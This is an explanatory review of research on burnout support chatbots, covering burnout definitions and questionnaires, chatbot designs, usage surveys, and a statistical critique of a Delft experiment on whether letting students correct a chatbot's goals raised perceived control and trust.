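# Burnout support chatbots: trust, perceived control and human-likeness in user studies

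## Burnout, support chatbots and the terms used to study trust

Burnout support chatbots are programs that talk with people who are worn out by work or study. A user describes their day, and the program responds with questions, sympathy, an exercise or a suggested goal. Some are health products with a narrow purpose, while others are general assistants, such as ChatGPT, that people use late at night because nobody else is awake to talk to.

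Researchers study trust in support chatbots because online mental health programmes tend to lose users over time, and people who doubt that a chatbot is safe or useful have little reason to return to it. In a small experiment at Delft University of Technology, *Trust and Perceived Control in Burnout Support Chatbots* (Degachi, Al Owayyed and Tielman, 2023) tested whether students would trust such a chatbot more if they could correct it. The paper uses terms from occupational psychology, computing and statistics.

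### Burnout, stress and depression

The World Health Organization's *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019) defines burnout as a syndrome resulting from chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed. Its three dimensions are exhaustion, mental distance from one's job (or cynicism about it), and reduced professional efficacy. The organization lists burnout among the reasons people seek health services but does not class it as a medical condition.

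This definition closely follows the work of the psychologist Christina Maslach, who began interviewing care workers in the 1970s. *Understanding the burnout experience* (Maslach and Leiter, 2016) describes three dimensions of burnout, which are overwhelming exhaustion, cynical detachment from the job, and a sense of achieving little. Older papers call the second dimension "depersonalisation" and the third "reduced personal accomplishment". Those names suited nurses and social workers, for whom detachment meant becoming emotionally distant from the people in their care. On this account, a burnt-out teacher is still tired after the weekend, no longer cares whether the class learns anything, and thinks her lessons make no difference.

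Ordinary stress is shorter and narrower than burnout. In *Job Burnout*, Maslach, Schaufeli and Leiter (2001) call burnout a prolonged response to chronic stressors. A student may be exhausted during a bad exam week, but the exhaustion lifts when the exams end, and she probably still cares about her degree.

Whether a student can have burnout depends on the definition. The World Health Organization advises using the term only for work, but Degachi and colleagues apply it to students, as does much other research. The wider usage seems reasonable, since a doctoral student has deadlines, a supervisor and output that other people judge.

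Depression is much harder to separate from burnout. Its main symptoms are low mood and a loss of interest or pleasure, but exhaustion is also common. Bianchi and Schonfeld (2023) argue in *Examining the evidence base for burnout* that burnout is not a coherent syndrome. A syndrome's symptoms should occur together, yet exhaustion typically correlates more strongly with depressive symptoms than with cynicism or inefficacy. They want the World Health Organization to delete the category.

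There is also respectable evidence for treating burnout and depression as distinct. Nadon, De Beer and Morin (2022), in *Should Burnout Be Conceptualized as a Mental Disorder?*, cite a meta-analysis by Koutsimani and colleagues that found overlap between the two but, on balance, supported keeping them apart. They also describe Tavella and Parker's study of 1,019 workers who said they had experienced both. The workers could usually name an outside cause for their burnout but had more trouble naming one for their depression. They also remembered more hope and self-esteem during burnout. About a fifth could not tell the two apart. Nadon and colleagues conclude that it is too early either to call burnout a mental disorder or to discard the idea. That seems right, although a study of people who already accept both labels is a weak test of whether the labels describe different conditions.

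The dispute matters for chatbots because the World Health Organization's classification excludes burnout when an adjustment, anxiety or mood disorder is present. Someone who tells a chatbot "I'm burnt out" may never have been examined for these disorders, and may have depression that needs treatment.

Researchers also don't know how common burnout is. Bianchi and Schonfeld (2024), in *Beliefs about burnout*, cite a study of nearly 7,000 surgical residents in which the share with burnout ranged from 3% to 91%, depending on how the researchers defined a case. They also question whether job stress causes burnout, as the official definition assumes. Guthier and colleagues pooled 48 longitudinal studies with 26,319 participants and found that job stressors had only small effects on burnout. The evidence that burnout leads to more job stress was stronger than the evidence for the reverse.

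### What the questionnaires count

Without an agreed diagnosis, researchers measure burnout by questionnaire, and the questionnaires do not count the same things.

The Maslach Burnout Inventory is the standard tool and covers all three dimensions. Its original form has 22 items: nine on emotional exhaustion, five on depersonalisation and eight on personal accomplishment, according to *Nationwide Survey of Work Environment, Work-Life Balance and Burnout among Psychiatrists*. A later version for any occupation, the General Survey, has 16. The Oldenburg Burnout Inventory also has 16 items, but scores exhaustion and disengagement and leaves out accomplishment. It mixes positively and negatively worded items because the Maslach items on exhaustion and cynicism are all worded negatively, which can make them cluster artificially. The Delft researchers used a shortened Oldenburg inventory.

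Two other questionnaires measure only exhaustion. The Copenhagen Burnout Inventory divides it by source into personal, work-related and client-related burnout (*A study on the relationship between role stress and job burnout*). The Shirom-Melamed Burnout Measure has 14 items: six on physical fatigue, five on cognitive weariness and three on emotional exhaustion. Lipsova, Mrazova and colleagues (2026) used it with Czech factory and office staff in *Could AI-Chatbot Help With Prevention of Burnout Syndrome?* A panel of 50 researchers and health professionals supported this narrower idea of burnout in 2021, when they agreed on a definition that mentions only exhaustion from prolonged problems at work (*When work interferes with life*).

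A doctoral student might hardly be able to read a page by evening but still love her subject and think her work is good. She would score high on the Shirom-Melamed measure, on half of the Oldenburg inventory, and on one of the three Maslach scales. A chatbot that helped her sleep could therefore look like a strong remedy for burnout or a partial one, depending on the questionnaire.

### Three kinds of support chatbot

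Suppose this student writes to a chatbot that she has slept four hours a night for weeks, cannot open her thesis and does not see the point any more. The reply depends on how the chatbot works.

A scripted chatbot follows a decision tree that its designers wrote in advance, and it may not process her sentence at all. It displays a line of thanks and three buttons, for sleep, workload and mood, and sends the exercise for the one she presses. If she presses "sleep", she gets a sleep exercise but no response to her remark about not seeing the point. Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* that early versions of Woebot and Wysa, two well-known mental health chatbots, worked mainly this way.

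An intent classifier accepts free text and matches it to a list of things a user might mean. The developers write the list, with entries such as "reports poor sleep", "reports low motivation" or "wants to stop", and supply sample sentences for each. A statistical model trained on the samples scores every new message against the list, and the program returns the reply that the developers wrote for the highest-scoring entry. The student's message fits several entries. If "reports poor sleep" scores 0.45 and "reports low motivation" 0.40, she gets the reply about sleep. If the model classifies "I don't see the point any more" as "wants to stop", she gets a goodbye message. The Delft chatbot used an intent classifier, and it kept misclassifying what its users meant even after the researchers simplified its conversations.

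A large language model writes each reply anew by predicting which words are likely to come next, so nobody checks the wording beforehand. A chatbot built on one can respond to all three parts of the message and ask whether the student sees no point in the thesis or no point in living. It can also give a warm, fluent answer that never asks this. Therabot, a language-model chatbot developed by Dartmouth College, was trained on cognitive behavioural therapy techniques. General assistants such as ChatGPT were not built for therapy, and Bernaerts and colleagues warn that nobody has adequately validated these assistants' safety or effectiveness for mental health support.

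Designers can also limit what such a system does. Lipsova and colleagues restricted their Czech chatbot to expert-selected material, capped it at ten messages a day, and trained it to recognise signs of a crisis and refer the user to a helpline. Its first message told users that it was a chatbot and not a professional.

Users usually notice at once when an intent classifier misreads a message, but a language model's mistake may read like good advice. Applying a result about trust in an intent classifier to ChatGPT therefore requires further argument.

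### How many people use AI for support

Survey estimates run from about a tenth of people to about two fifths, largely because the surveys put different questions to different groups.

The lowest figure comes from the United States, where one in ten adults surveyed reported using chatbots for emotional support. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026 and reported the results in *Americans and AI 2026*. The share was 20% among adults under 30 and 2% among those aged 65 and over (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). About half of the adults surveyed did not use chatbots at all.

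British figures are higher. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) surveyed 2,028 people for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and 33% had used AI in the past year for emotional purposes, which included companionship and social interaction as well as support. Only 8% did any of this weekly. Enock and Margetts (2026) report a similar figure of 31% in *Large Language Models in the UK*, but it covers only people who use language models at least once a week, and it includes asking for help with important decisions.

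The RAND Corporation found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, up from 13.1% a year earlier, The Washington Times (2026) reported. The highest share comes from Bernaerts and colleagues, who studied a narrow group of 181 applied psychology students in Belgium, 40.4% of whom said they had used AI chatbots for their mental health. Most of these users did so rarely, and none did so daily. Of the 42 who were or had been in therapy, 35 had not told their therapist.

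None of these figures is specific to burnout, though people under strain appear to be overrepresented. Gawel's *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (2026) reports that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI use it for help with their mental health, as do almost half of those in severe distress. Leiden University's *AI as a listening ear* describes a survey of 4,600 people across several European countries, in which stress and anxiety were the main reasons for this use.

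One in ten is probably the safer estimate of how many American adults use chatbots for emotional support in the ordinary sense of the term, and habitual use is less common than headlines suggest.

### Trust and its neighbours

Degachi and colleagues use Lee and See's definition of trust, which comes from work on automation. Trust is the belief that an agent "will help achieve an individual's goal" when the situation involves uncertainty and vulnerability. Uncertainty and vulnerability distinguish trust from expectation. A student who asks a chatbot for the capital of Peru can check the answer and loses little if it is wrong. If she tells the chatbot that she is failing her degree and asks what to do, she cannot know beforehand whether the advice is sound, and she could lose a lot if it is bad.

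Researchers in this area repeatedly study two parts of trust, benevolence and competence. They also study three aspects of how the user experiences the system, and suspect that each affects trust. The example of using a satnav to drive through an unfamiliar city at night shows how all five differ.

| Term | Meaning | With the satnav |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | Belief that the system protects the user's wellbeing | The driver believes the route serves her, and not some petrol station that paid for the traffic |
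| Competence | Belief that the system is good at its task | She believes it has the roads right |
| Perceived control | Sense of being able to change what the system does | She feels that pressing "avoid motorways" changes the route |
| Anthropomorphism | Attributing human characteristics to something that is not human | She calls it "he" and apologises for a missed turn |
| Closeness | Sense of intimacy with the system | She misses it when she drives a hire car |

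A driver may rate her satnav's maps highly but suspect it of serving advertisers. She sees it as high in competence but low in benevolence. If she presses "avoid motorways" every evening, unaware that a software fault has disabled the button, she has high perceived control but no actual control. Many people also talk to their satnav without feeling attached to it.

Some of these terms vary between papers. The Delft researchers call anthropomorphism "humanness", which concerns traits that people ascribe without thinking about it. To measure closeness, they showed each participant seven pairs of circles with different degrees of overlap and asked which pair best matched the relationship. They tried to raise perceived control through feedback incorporation, in which users correct the system's output and the system acts on the correction.

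Trust also differs from reliance. Trust is a belief, whereas reliance means acting on a chatbot's support or turning to it regularly. A person who faces a six-month wait for a therapist may rely on a chatbot she hardly trusts. Trust is misplaced when it is higher or lower than the system's ability warrants. Users who dismiss sound advice have therefore misplaced their trust, as have those who follow bad advice.

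### Reading the statistics

A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two scores rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. If students who feel more in control also rate a chatbot as more benevolent, *r* is positive. A positive *r* does not show why the scores are related, since a smooth conversation could have raised both.

An effect size measures how large a relation or difference is. Correlation is one kind. Another is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of scores. A gap of 3 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 6 gives an effect of 0.5, which by convention is medium. A 95% confidence interval shows how precise an estimate is. If a study were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. With 30 students, a correlation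 of 0.45 has an interval from about 0.11 to 0.70, so the true relation could be slight or very strong. With 300 students, the interval shrinks to about 0.35 to 0.54.

A Bayes factor is the ratio of how likely the data are under one hypothesis to how likely they are under another. A value of 7 means the data are seven times likelier under the first hypothesis, and a value near 1 favours neither. It does not give the probability that a hypothesis is true, which also depends on how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand. If the odds in favour of a hypothesis were 1 to 4 beforehand, a Bayes factor of 7 in its favour raises them to 7 to 4, a probability of about 64%.

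A moderator alters how strongly two other things are related. Researchers test for one by adding a product term to an equation:

trust = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × control + *b*₂ × attitude + *b*₃ × (control × attitude)

Here one extra point of perceived control goes with a change in trust of *b*₁ + *b*₃ × attitude. If *b*₃ is zero, the link between control and trust does not depend on attitude to AI. If *b*₃ is positive, the link is stronger among people who like AI.

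A manipulation check tests whether an experiment changed what the researchers intended to change. Researchers who give half their participants a "correct this" button to raise perceived control should ask both halves how much control they felt. If the answers do not differ, comparing trust between the groups can still show the button's effect, but it is weak evidence about the effect of feeling in control.

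## The Delft experiment: letting students correct a burnout chatbot

Industry guidelines, including Google's, recommend giving people some control over AI systems, but earlier experiments on correcting these systems had conflicting results on whether control increases trust. Degachi and colleagues tested this with a chatbot for stressed students. The project began as Degachi's master's thesis, completed in July 2022.

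The researchers expected that letting students correct the chatbot would affect the two main parts of trust in opposite ways. Students would be more likely to think it meant well (benevolence), since people in human teams tend to find decisions fairer when they have had a say in them. But they would be less likely to think it was good at its job (competence), since a user who corrects a mistake may remember it better than anything the chatbot got right.

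### How the chatbot chose its goals

The chatbot, M, talked with students and proposed goals for their recovery. The researchers built it with Rasa, a framework for making chatbots, and Degachi wrote the sample conversations that trained its intent classifier. Degachi and colleagues chose to let students correct the goals because therapists and clients build trust partly by agreeing on goals, and because goals help people change their behaviour.

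M falsely presented its goals as learned from the conversation. The program identified the most relevant goal for each participant from their answers to a shortened Oldenburg Burnout Inventory. M always proposed an irrelevant goal first, then the most relevant one, then another irrelevant one, whatever the participant typed.

The pretence was justified because a chatbot that really learned would have made better suggestions to the people who corrected it, and they might have trusted it more for that reason. The fixed order gave both groups suggestions of similar quality. It also made M seem to improve after its first mistake, but not to learn perfectly from a single correction.

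The weakness of this design is that it based relevance on a questionnaire. A student might like a goal the program had marked irrelevant, or dislike the one it had marked most relevant. Degachi and colleagues acknowledge that participants therefore did not all see the same mix of good and bad suggestions.

### One conversation in each condition

For the exhausted doctoral student who still loves her subject, a goal about rest is relevant but one about regaining interest is not, going by her Oldenburg answers. The two conversations below and their goals are invented.

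In the control condition, M asks about her week, and she types that she keeps falling asleep over her books. M proposes that she look for a part of her studies that interests her. She can only accept or reject each proposal, and she rejects this one. M then proposes that she stop work at eight each evening. Nine would suit her better, because she shares a laboratory and her turn ends at half past eight, but she can't change the time, so she accepts eight. Finally, M proposes that she write down every day why her subject matters, and she rejects that too.

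In the experimental condition, M begins with the same unhelpful goal, but the student can correct it. She types that she would rather get more sleep, and M accepts the change. M then proposes that she stop work at eight. She assumes that M has learned from her correction, although it would have proposed this goal next whatever she typed. She changes eight to nine. Next, M proposes the daily note about her subject, and she has to correct M again.

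Students in the experimental condition control the wording of their goals but not what M proposes next, though they may well feel that they control that too.

Both conversations also depend on M interpreting her messages correctly. If she answers the first proposal with "not really, I just need sleep" and the intent classifier labels this as a goodbye, the conversation ends before she has seen the relevant goal. This could happen in either condition, and being able to correct a goal does little to help someone whose messages the chatbot misinterprets.

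### What the questionnaires asked

Participants consented, answered questions about their background and rated their attitude to AI. The survey software then assigned them at random to one of the two conditions. After a single conversation with M, they completed the remaining questionnaires and answered three open questions. The whole task took 25 to 35 minutes.

Degachi and colleagues measured trust with the 12-item Human-Computer Trust Scale, leaving out the items on perceived risk. *It Brought the Model to Life* (2025), a study of interactive models for blind people, gives the wording of a 12-item version, with three items each for benevolence, competence, risk and what the Delft researchers call general trust.

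| What the scale measured | Format | What participants judged |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to AI | 2 items, 1 to 5 | How interested they were in using AI in daily life, and how they felt about its becoming more common |
| Benevolence | 3 items, 1 to 5 | Whether M would act in their interest, do its best to help, and take an interest in their needs |
| Competence | 3 items, 1 to 5 | Whether M was effective, did its job well, and had the functions they expected |
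| General trust | 3 items, 1 to 5 | Whether they could depend on M completely, always rely on it, and trust its information |
| Perceived control | 5 pairs of opposite statements, 1 to 7 | Which statement in each pair came closer to their experience |
| Usability | 2 items, 1 to 7 | Whether M met their needs and was easy to use |
| Humanness | 4 items, 1 to 10 | How well descriptions such as "likeable" fitted M |
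| Closeness | 1 choice from 7 pictures | Which pair of overlapping circles matched their relationship with M |

Trust involves vulnerability, but the researchers left out the perceived risk items and so could not tell whether participants felt they had anything to lose by talking to M.

One of the competence items also performed poorly in a later study. Beltrão, Sousa and Lamas (2025), in *Assessing the Measurement Invariance of the Human–Computer Trust Scale*, tested a newer version of the scale on 586 people in five countries, using facial recognition as the example. They dropped the item about whether a system has all the functions a person would expect because it fitted poorly with the other competence items, especially in Singapore and Estonia. The item may have worked better for a chatbot, but a weak item affects a three-item scale more than a longer one.

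The most important scale here measures perceived control, which the experiment depended on changing. It comes from Yu (2019), *Effects of timing on users’ perceived control when interacting with intelligent systems*, a Cambridge thesis about rhythm. In Yu's three experiments, people responded to simple images, responded to sounds, or labelled text with a computer's help. A predictable rhythm helped to preserve their sense of control.

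Degachi and colleagues adapted Yu's scale to their chatbot. They replaced a statement about controlling the pace with "I was controlling M's understanding of me". They also replaced a statement that the software intended to challenge the user with one that M intended to complete its own task. In the final version, participants placed themselves between these pairs of statements:

- M adapted to me, or I adapted to M.
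- I was controlling M's understanding of me, or M was.
- M intended to help me, or to complete its own task.
- I felt relaxed, or stressed.
- I felt confident using the system, or unconfident.

The statements that suggest more control are at the low end of the scale, so a raw score of 1 means more control than a raw score of 7.

Only the second pair is directly about control, and none mentions goals. A student could feel relaxed and confident because the conversation was easy, even if she could not change anything, or feel stressed because M kept misreading her, even if she corrected all three goals. The third pair is about whether M intended to help, which is very close to the benevolence item about whether M would do its best to help. A student who thought M wanted to help her would therefore tend to score higher on both perceived control and benevolence, whether or not she felt in control.

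### Who took part and who finished

Degachi and colleagues recruited 109 people in two weeks by snowball sampling, in which participants pass the invitation on to people they know. Participants had to be over 18, comfortable in English, and either at university or recently graduated. The researchers did not screen anyone for burnout because they assumed that students live with some stress. That assumption is reasonable, but the results may not apply to people who are too exhausted to work.

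Only 35 of the 109 submitted the questionnaire. The percentages Degachi and colleagues give for participants' backgrounds fit a total of 30 people, probably because some left those questions blank. A total of 30 would mean 19 women, 10 men and one person of another gender. It would also mean 11 undergraduates, 9 postgraduates and 10 recent graduates. The paper describes M as a chatbot for postgraduates, yet they were the smallest of the three groups. Only three people rated their technical skills as below average.

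Losing two thirds of the participants is a bigger problem than the small final sample. Random assignment makes two groups comparable at the start, but they stay comparable only if similar people drop out of each. Suppose impatient students in the control group quit when they could not fix a bad goal, while those in the experimental group fixed it and carried on. The students left in the control group would then be more patient on average, and might rate M more kindly. Degachi and colleagues do not report how many people left each group or when.

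Degachi and colleagues also changed the chatbot partway through the study. They removed some branches of the conversation to reduce misclassifications, which seemed less severe afterwards. Of the 19 people recruited before the change, 4 were in the control group and 15 in the experimental group. Assigning each person by coin toss would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time, and they do not explain the imbalance.

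The imbalance could have hidden a real effect. If the experimental group contained more people who had used the worse version of M, their frustration would have lowered their sense of control while the option to correct goals raised it. Degachi and colleagues expected the change to help people finish the conversation without affecting how usable they found M, because the problem remained. That is hard to accept if the misunderstandings became less severe. The paper does not report how many of the early recruits were still in the final comparison.

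### The failed manipulation check

Before comparing the two groups' trust, Degachi and colleagues checked whether the option to correct goals had made people feel more in control. They first excluded 11 of the 35 participants because these 11 said they had seen one goal or none, and so had hardly used the feature. They excluded one more person for missing answers, leaving 12 in the control group and 11 in the experimental group.

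The chatbot, M, was supposed to show everyone three goals, but those 11 people excluded early on, nearly a third of everyone who finished the study, reported seeing at most one. Some may have miscounted, but the researchers could not check because they had not logged the conversations.

The Bayes factor for the comparison was 0.985, so the data were about equally likely whether or not correcting goals raised perceived control.

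Degachi and colleagues call the manipulation "ineffective", which is stronger than this result allows. In groups of 12 and 11, identical average scores would have given a Bayes factor of about 0.4, so the groups probably differed somewhat, but the study was too small to tell whether that difference was more than chance. At this size, the 95% confidence interval for a difference between two averages extends nearly 0.9 standard deviations in each direction, so a medium effect of 0.5 could easily go undetected. The researchers estimate that they needed between 154 and 216 participants to study an effect of that size.

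Their explanation is that misunderstood messages affected people's sense of control so strongly that they outweighed any effect of correcting goals. The written answers support this, since several participants described confusion or technical trouble. It also makes sense, because people have little reason to feel in control of what M understands if it keeps misreading them. However, the check had already excluded many of the people whose conversations went worst, and without logs nobody can tell how often M misread the rest.

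Other features of the study may have contributed. Participants in the control group could already reject goals, so the experiment compared some control with slightly more. The scale for perceived control covered stress and confidence but not the goals that people could or could not change. M's third suggestion was irrelevant even for participants who had carefully corrected the first, which may have weakened their sense that corrections mattered.

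After the check failed, Degachi and colleagues decided not to compare trust between the two groups. Instead, they brought back the people they had excluded and examined how perceived control correlated with trust across the whole sample, whatever had caused that sense of control. Dropping the comparison seems a pity, since it could still have shown how the option itself affected trust. The estimate would have been imprecise, but a later researcher could have combined it with estimates from other studies.

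### What participants wrote about correcting goals

The first open question was whether M's recommendations had improved during the conversation, and why. Of the 31 people who answered, 25 gave an opinion on this: 13 (52%) said yes, 11 said no and one was neutral. The other six mostly wrote about technical problems, including M not understanding what they wrote.

People who saw an improvement mentioned M's supportiveness, adaptability and competence. One wrote that M "came up with [the] right conclusions". Five of the 11 who saw no improvement gave M's lack of competence as a reason.

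These answers show how easily people can think a chatbot is learning when it isn't. M suggested an irrelevant goal, then a relevant one, then an irrelevant one again, without learning anything. A participant who remembered the second suggestion best could honestly report an improvement. Degachi and colleagues suspect that even being able to reject a goal made people feel that M was adapting to them. If so, the control group had much of the experience the researchers had meant only for the experimental group.

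The second question was whether being able to change the suggested goals mattered to participants. Of the 26 people with a codable answer, 20 (77%) wanted or valued it, five were not interested and one was neutral. Supporters wrote about autonomy and personal relevance, and one said it would make M "more customisable and relevant to me". Only one of the five uninterested participants complained about the effort, calling it "too much trouble".

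The 77% combines students who had used the feature with students who were only imagining it. It also covers only those who stayed to the end, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 89%. Since even the low end is a majority, it is fair to conclude that most of these students liked the idea of correcting a chatbot's goals.

Degachi and colleagues conclude that including the feature would be a justified design choice. I would justify it only by the students' wishes, since the experiment could not show that the feature raised trust or even perceived control.

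Participants also answered a third question, about what had most affected their trust in M. The published results don't include a count of the answers, which might have shown whether misunderstandings affected trust more than the ability to correct goals did.

### How a language-model chatbot would differ

A chatbot built on a large language model in 2026 would probably interpret "not really, I just need sleep" correctly. It could also work out a suitable goal from the conversation, so it would not need to simulate learning.

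The closest recent comparison is *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (Schimpf, Maier and colleagues, 2026). In December 2024, the researchers asked 543 people in the United Kingdom to set a personal goal with one of five chatbots. One worked like a plain form and another followed a script. The other three used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to add tailored suggestions, feedback or both to the scripted steps. All participants reached the end of the conversation, some after more than 30 turns.

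Everyone also finished the conversation with the scripted chatbot, because it moved to the next step after any reply, so the language model was not the only reason participants reached the end. The recruitment platform also paid them, which gave them a reason to finish. The Delft researchers could have avoided many of M's misunderstandings in 2022 by using buttons or a simpler script, though the conversation would have felt less natural.

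In this experiment, the chatbot gave feedback to users, whereas in the Delft study students gave feedback to the chatbot. The chatbot checked the user's goal and asked for whatever was missing, such as a deadline. Independent raters scored how specific the finished goals were, from 0 to 4. The average was 2.74 with the scripted chatbot and 3.41 with the chatbot that added feedback. Tailored suggestions without feedback did not help, averaging 2.63. M also relied on suggesting goals, so better suggestions alone might not have made it much more useful.

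Participants who used the chatbot with both suggestions and feedback set better goals but reported a weaker intention to act than those who used the plain form, although the difference was fairly small (*r* = 0.24). Schimpf and colleagues offer several possible reasons, including that people may have seen how much work a goal involved once they had spelled it out, or may have felt that the chatbot was taking over. They did not measure perceived control, so their data cannot settle which explanation is right. If the second is correct, a chatbot that interprets its users' messages perfectly could still leave them feeling less in control than a form would.

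Repeating the Delft experiment with a language model would bring a new difficulty, because such a model accepts corrections by default. A student in the control group could type that she prefers nine o'clock to eight, and the chatbot would probably accept the change. The researchers would have to instruct it to refuse. Being understood and then refused might annoy her more than having no option to correct the goal, and the experiment would then also measure the effect of the refusal.

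Keeping the suggestions equally good in both groups would also take more work. Schimpf and colleagues divided the conversation into steps and gave the model separate instructions for each. When a step seemed complete, the model sent a request to move on, and the server checked the request before starting the next step. They also kept the model's temperature, which controls how much its wording varies, close to zero because higher values sometimes made it stray from its instructions. A new version of M could use the same method to propose a fixed sequence of goals while the model handles the rest of the conversation.

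Schimpf and colleagues' system stored every message. With a similar record, the Delft researchers could have counted how often M misread each participant and tested whether those it misread more often felt less in control.

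## What the Delft correlations between control and trust show

Degachi and colleagues correlated perceived control with trust across both groups, using the 33 students who had answered enough questions. Students who felt more in control tended to think that M, the chatbot, meant well. They also tended to rate its competence and their general trust in it higher, but these correlations were weaker.

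| Part of trust | Correlation with perceived control | 95% confidence interval | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 0.448 | 0.12 to 0.69 | 7.150 |
| Competence | 0.291 | −0.06 to 0.58 | 1.232 |
| General trust | 0.222 | −0.13 to 0.53 | 0.749 |

The correlations and Bayes factors come from the paper, and the intervals come from the calculation in the next subsection. Each Bayes factor compares the hypothesis that there is a correlation with the hypothesis that there is none. Someone who started at even odds would end up 88% sure of a correlation with benevolence, 55% sure of one with competence and 43% sure of one with general trust. By convention, a factor between 3 and 10 is moderate evidence, and one between a third and 3 is "anecdotal". The evidence on benevolence stayed moderate under every prior the researchers tried.

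The researchers had predicted that students who felt more in control would think M kinder but less competent. The results support the prediction about benevolence but count against the one about competence, because that correlation was positive and its interval extends only slightly below zero. The paper's conclusion also states that perceived control did not affect competence or general trust, but the data cannot show that. A Bayes factor of 1.232 slightly favours a correlation. In the discussion, which is more careful, the researchers expect that a larger sample would show links with both.

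Lower scores on the questionnaire meant more control, and the paper does not mention reversing them. The researchers presumably did, because otherwise the positive correlation would mean that students who felt less in control thought M was kinder.

### Working out an interval for 33 students

A correlation cannot go above 1, so the uncertainty around a fairly high one is lopsided, with more room below than above. Fisher's transformation stretches the scale to make the uncertainty roughly symmetrical. For benevolence, the calculation has four steps:

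1. Transform the correlation: *z* = ½ ln[(1 + 0.448) / (1 − 0.448)] = 0.482.
2. Find the standard error, which depends only on the number of people: 1 / √(33 − 3) = 0.183.
3. Go 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which gives 0.124 and 0.840.
4. Transform these two values back into correlations, which gives 0.12 and 0.69.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that goes with variation in the other. Across this interval, perceived control would account for anywhere from less than 2% to 47% of the differences in how benevolent students thought M was. The paper's own Bayesian interval for the correlation, 0.08 to 0.63, is about as wide.

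Even these intervals are probably too narrow. The formula treats the 33 students as independent, but they recruited their friends, and friends may share opinions about chatbots.

Degachi's 2022 master's thesis reports the same correlation and Bayes factor for benevolence. It describes the same students, so it does not count as a replication.

### Comparing benevolence with competence

Degachi and colleagues suggest that control might be tied to benevolence in particular, through a sense of fairness. If so, control should correlate more strongly with benevolence than with competence, and it is not enough for one correlation to be statistically significant and the other not. Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), who introduce the free software *cocor* for such comparisons, point out that the two correlations must be tested directly against each other. *Are alternative variables in a set differently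 associated with a target variable?* calls it malpractice to test each one separately and compare the outcomes, as is commonly done.

With the 33 people in the Delft study, a correlation must exceed about 0.34 to be significant in a conventional test. The correlation between control and benevolence is above that threshold and the one between control and competence is below it, although they differ by only 0.157. The heavy overlap between the intervals in the table doesn't settle whether the two correlations really differ either, because the same students supplied both and some of the chance error affects both alike.

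Williams's test takes this into account. It needs a third correlation, between benevolence and competence themselves, which the paper does not report. With *r*₁ for control and benevolence, *r*₂ for control and competence, and *r*₃ for benevolence and competence, the formula is:

*t* = (*r*₁ − *r*₂) × √{ (*n* − 1)(1 + *r*₃) / [ 2*D*(*n* − 1)/(*n* − 3) + *m*²(1 − *r*₃)³ ] }

Here *m* is the average of *r*₁ and *r*₂, and *D* = 1 − *r*₁² − *r*₂² − *r*₃² + 2*r*₁*r*₂*r*₃. If *r*₃ is 0.6, then *D* is 0.511 and *m* is 0.370. The fraction inside the square root is 51.2 / 1.099, or 46.6, and its root is 6.83. Multiplying this by the gap of 0.157 gives *t* = 1.07. With 33 people, *t* must exceed 2.04 for the gap to be statistically significant.

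The value of 0.6 is an assumption, but other studies give an idea of what is realistic. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.51 between ability and benevolence for an AI assistant built into a platform. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.63 between competence and a combined measure of benevolence and integrity, based on surveys in China and the United States. In *Modeling Trust in COVID-19 Contact-Tracing Apps Using the Human-Computer Trust Scale*, Sousa and Kalju (2022) gave 78 Estonians a version of the trust scale used in the Delft study and found a correlation of 0.75, the highest of the three.

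| Correlation between benevolence and competence | Where the value comes from | Williams's *t* for the Delft gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | AI assistant built into a platform | 0.97 |
| 0.60 | Round figure | 1.07 |
| 0.63 | Generative AI, China and the United States | 1.12 |
| 0.75 | Estonian contact-tracing app | 1.35 |
| 0.88 | Roughly the lowest value that would make the gap significant | 2.04 |

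None of the published values comes close to making the gap significant. If the Delft students' ratings of benevolence and competence did correlate at 0.88, the students would hardly have been distinguishing between the two, and it would make little sense to ask which one was related to control.

People may not always distinguish benevolence from competence. In *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026), the researchers analysed which questionnaire items 455 people answered in similar ways. Two of the three benevolence items grouped with the competence items, and the researchers dropped those two.

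### Other explanations for the link with benevolence

The paper concludes that perceived control was found "to positively impact perceived agent benevolence". This is a causal claim, but the study randomized only whether students could correct their goals, not whether they felt in control. Several other explanations would also account for the correlation.

One possible explanation is that trust raised the feeling of control. A student who decides from M's first friendly message that it is on her side might relax, feel confident and assume that M is adapting to her, which would all raise her score for perceived control. The timing of the questions does not rule this out, because students rated both control and benevolence after the conversation.

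Another possibility is that a smooth conversation raised both ratings. If M understands what a student types, the student will probably feel in control and think that M cares about her needs. If smoothness correlated at 0.67 with each rating, it would produce a correlation of 0.45 between them (0.67 × 0.67) even if neither affected the other. With weaker correlations of 0.6 and 0.5, smoothness would account for 0.30 of the observed 0.448, and the correlation among students whose conversations went equally well would be about 0.21.

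This explanation is hard to dismiss, because the researchers attribute the failed manipulation to misunderstood messages. If they are right, differences in perceived control largely reflected how well M had understood each person. The 33 also included students, perhaps as many as 11, who had seen at most one goal. If these students gave M low marks for everything, they could create a correlation that did not exist among the rest. The paper does not report the correlation without them.

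There is some evidence on the other side. Usability, a rough measure of smoothness, helped predict competence and general trust but was not in any of the five best models of benevolence. But the measure has only two questions, and a student may find a chatbot easy to use even when it misreads her.

Rating habits may also explain the correlation between control and benevolence. A student who ticked high numbers without much thought would rate M as benevolent but appear to have felt little control, because low numbers meant more control. This habit would weaken the correlation. A student who was generous to M would strengthen it by choosing the favourable end of every scale, whichever side it was on. Such generosity should also link control to competence and general trust, and those correlations are positive. They are lower than the one for benevolence, but Williams's test cannot confirm even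 the gap with competence, so generosity remains a possible explanation.

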